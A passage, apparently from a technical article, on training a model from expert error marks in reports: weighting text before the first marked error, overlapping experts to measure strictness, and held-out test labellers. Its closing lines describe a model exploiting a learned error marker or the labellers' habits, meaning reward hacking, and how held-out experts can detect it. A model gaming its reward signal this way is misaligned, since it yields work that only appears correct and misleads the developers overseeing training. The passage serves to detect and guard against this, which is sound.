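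Zhang and colleagues' method raises the probability of unmarked text before the first marked error and ignores unmarked text after it. They consider the later text less relevant because it follows from a mistake that the improved model shouldn't make. The rule also limits the harm from missed errors, because the model learns to repeat only those that come before the first mark. It doesn't limit this harm in reports without any marks, but for these a developer could have experts confirm the sentences they have checked and give the rest of the text a reward of zero.

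**Overlap between experts.** In the formula above, the error depends on the number of experts and the number of labels, not on whether two experts read the same report. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore reduce the effect of personal standards by dividing most of the reports among several experts. Some reports still need to go to more than one expert, because otherwise nobody can tell a strict expert from one who received worse reports.

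The developer can also use the overlapping reports to find which kinds of label are reliable enough to use at full weight. Some experts should mark only test reports, so that their labels stay out of the training data. If the learned marker's score keeps rising while these experts find more errors in the model's new reports, the model is probably exploiting the marker or the habits of the experts whose labels trained the marker. The developer should then stop training.
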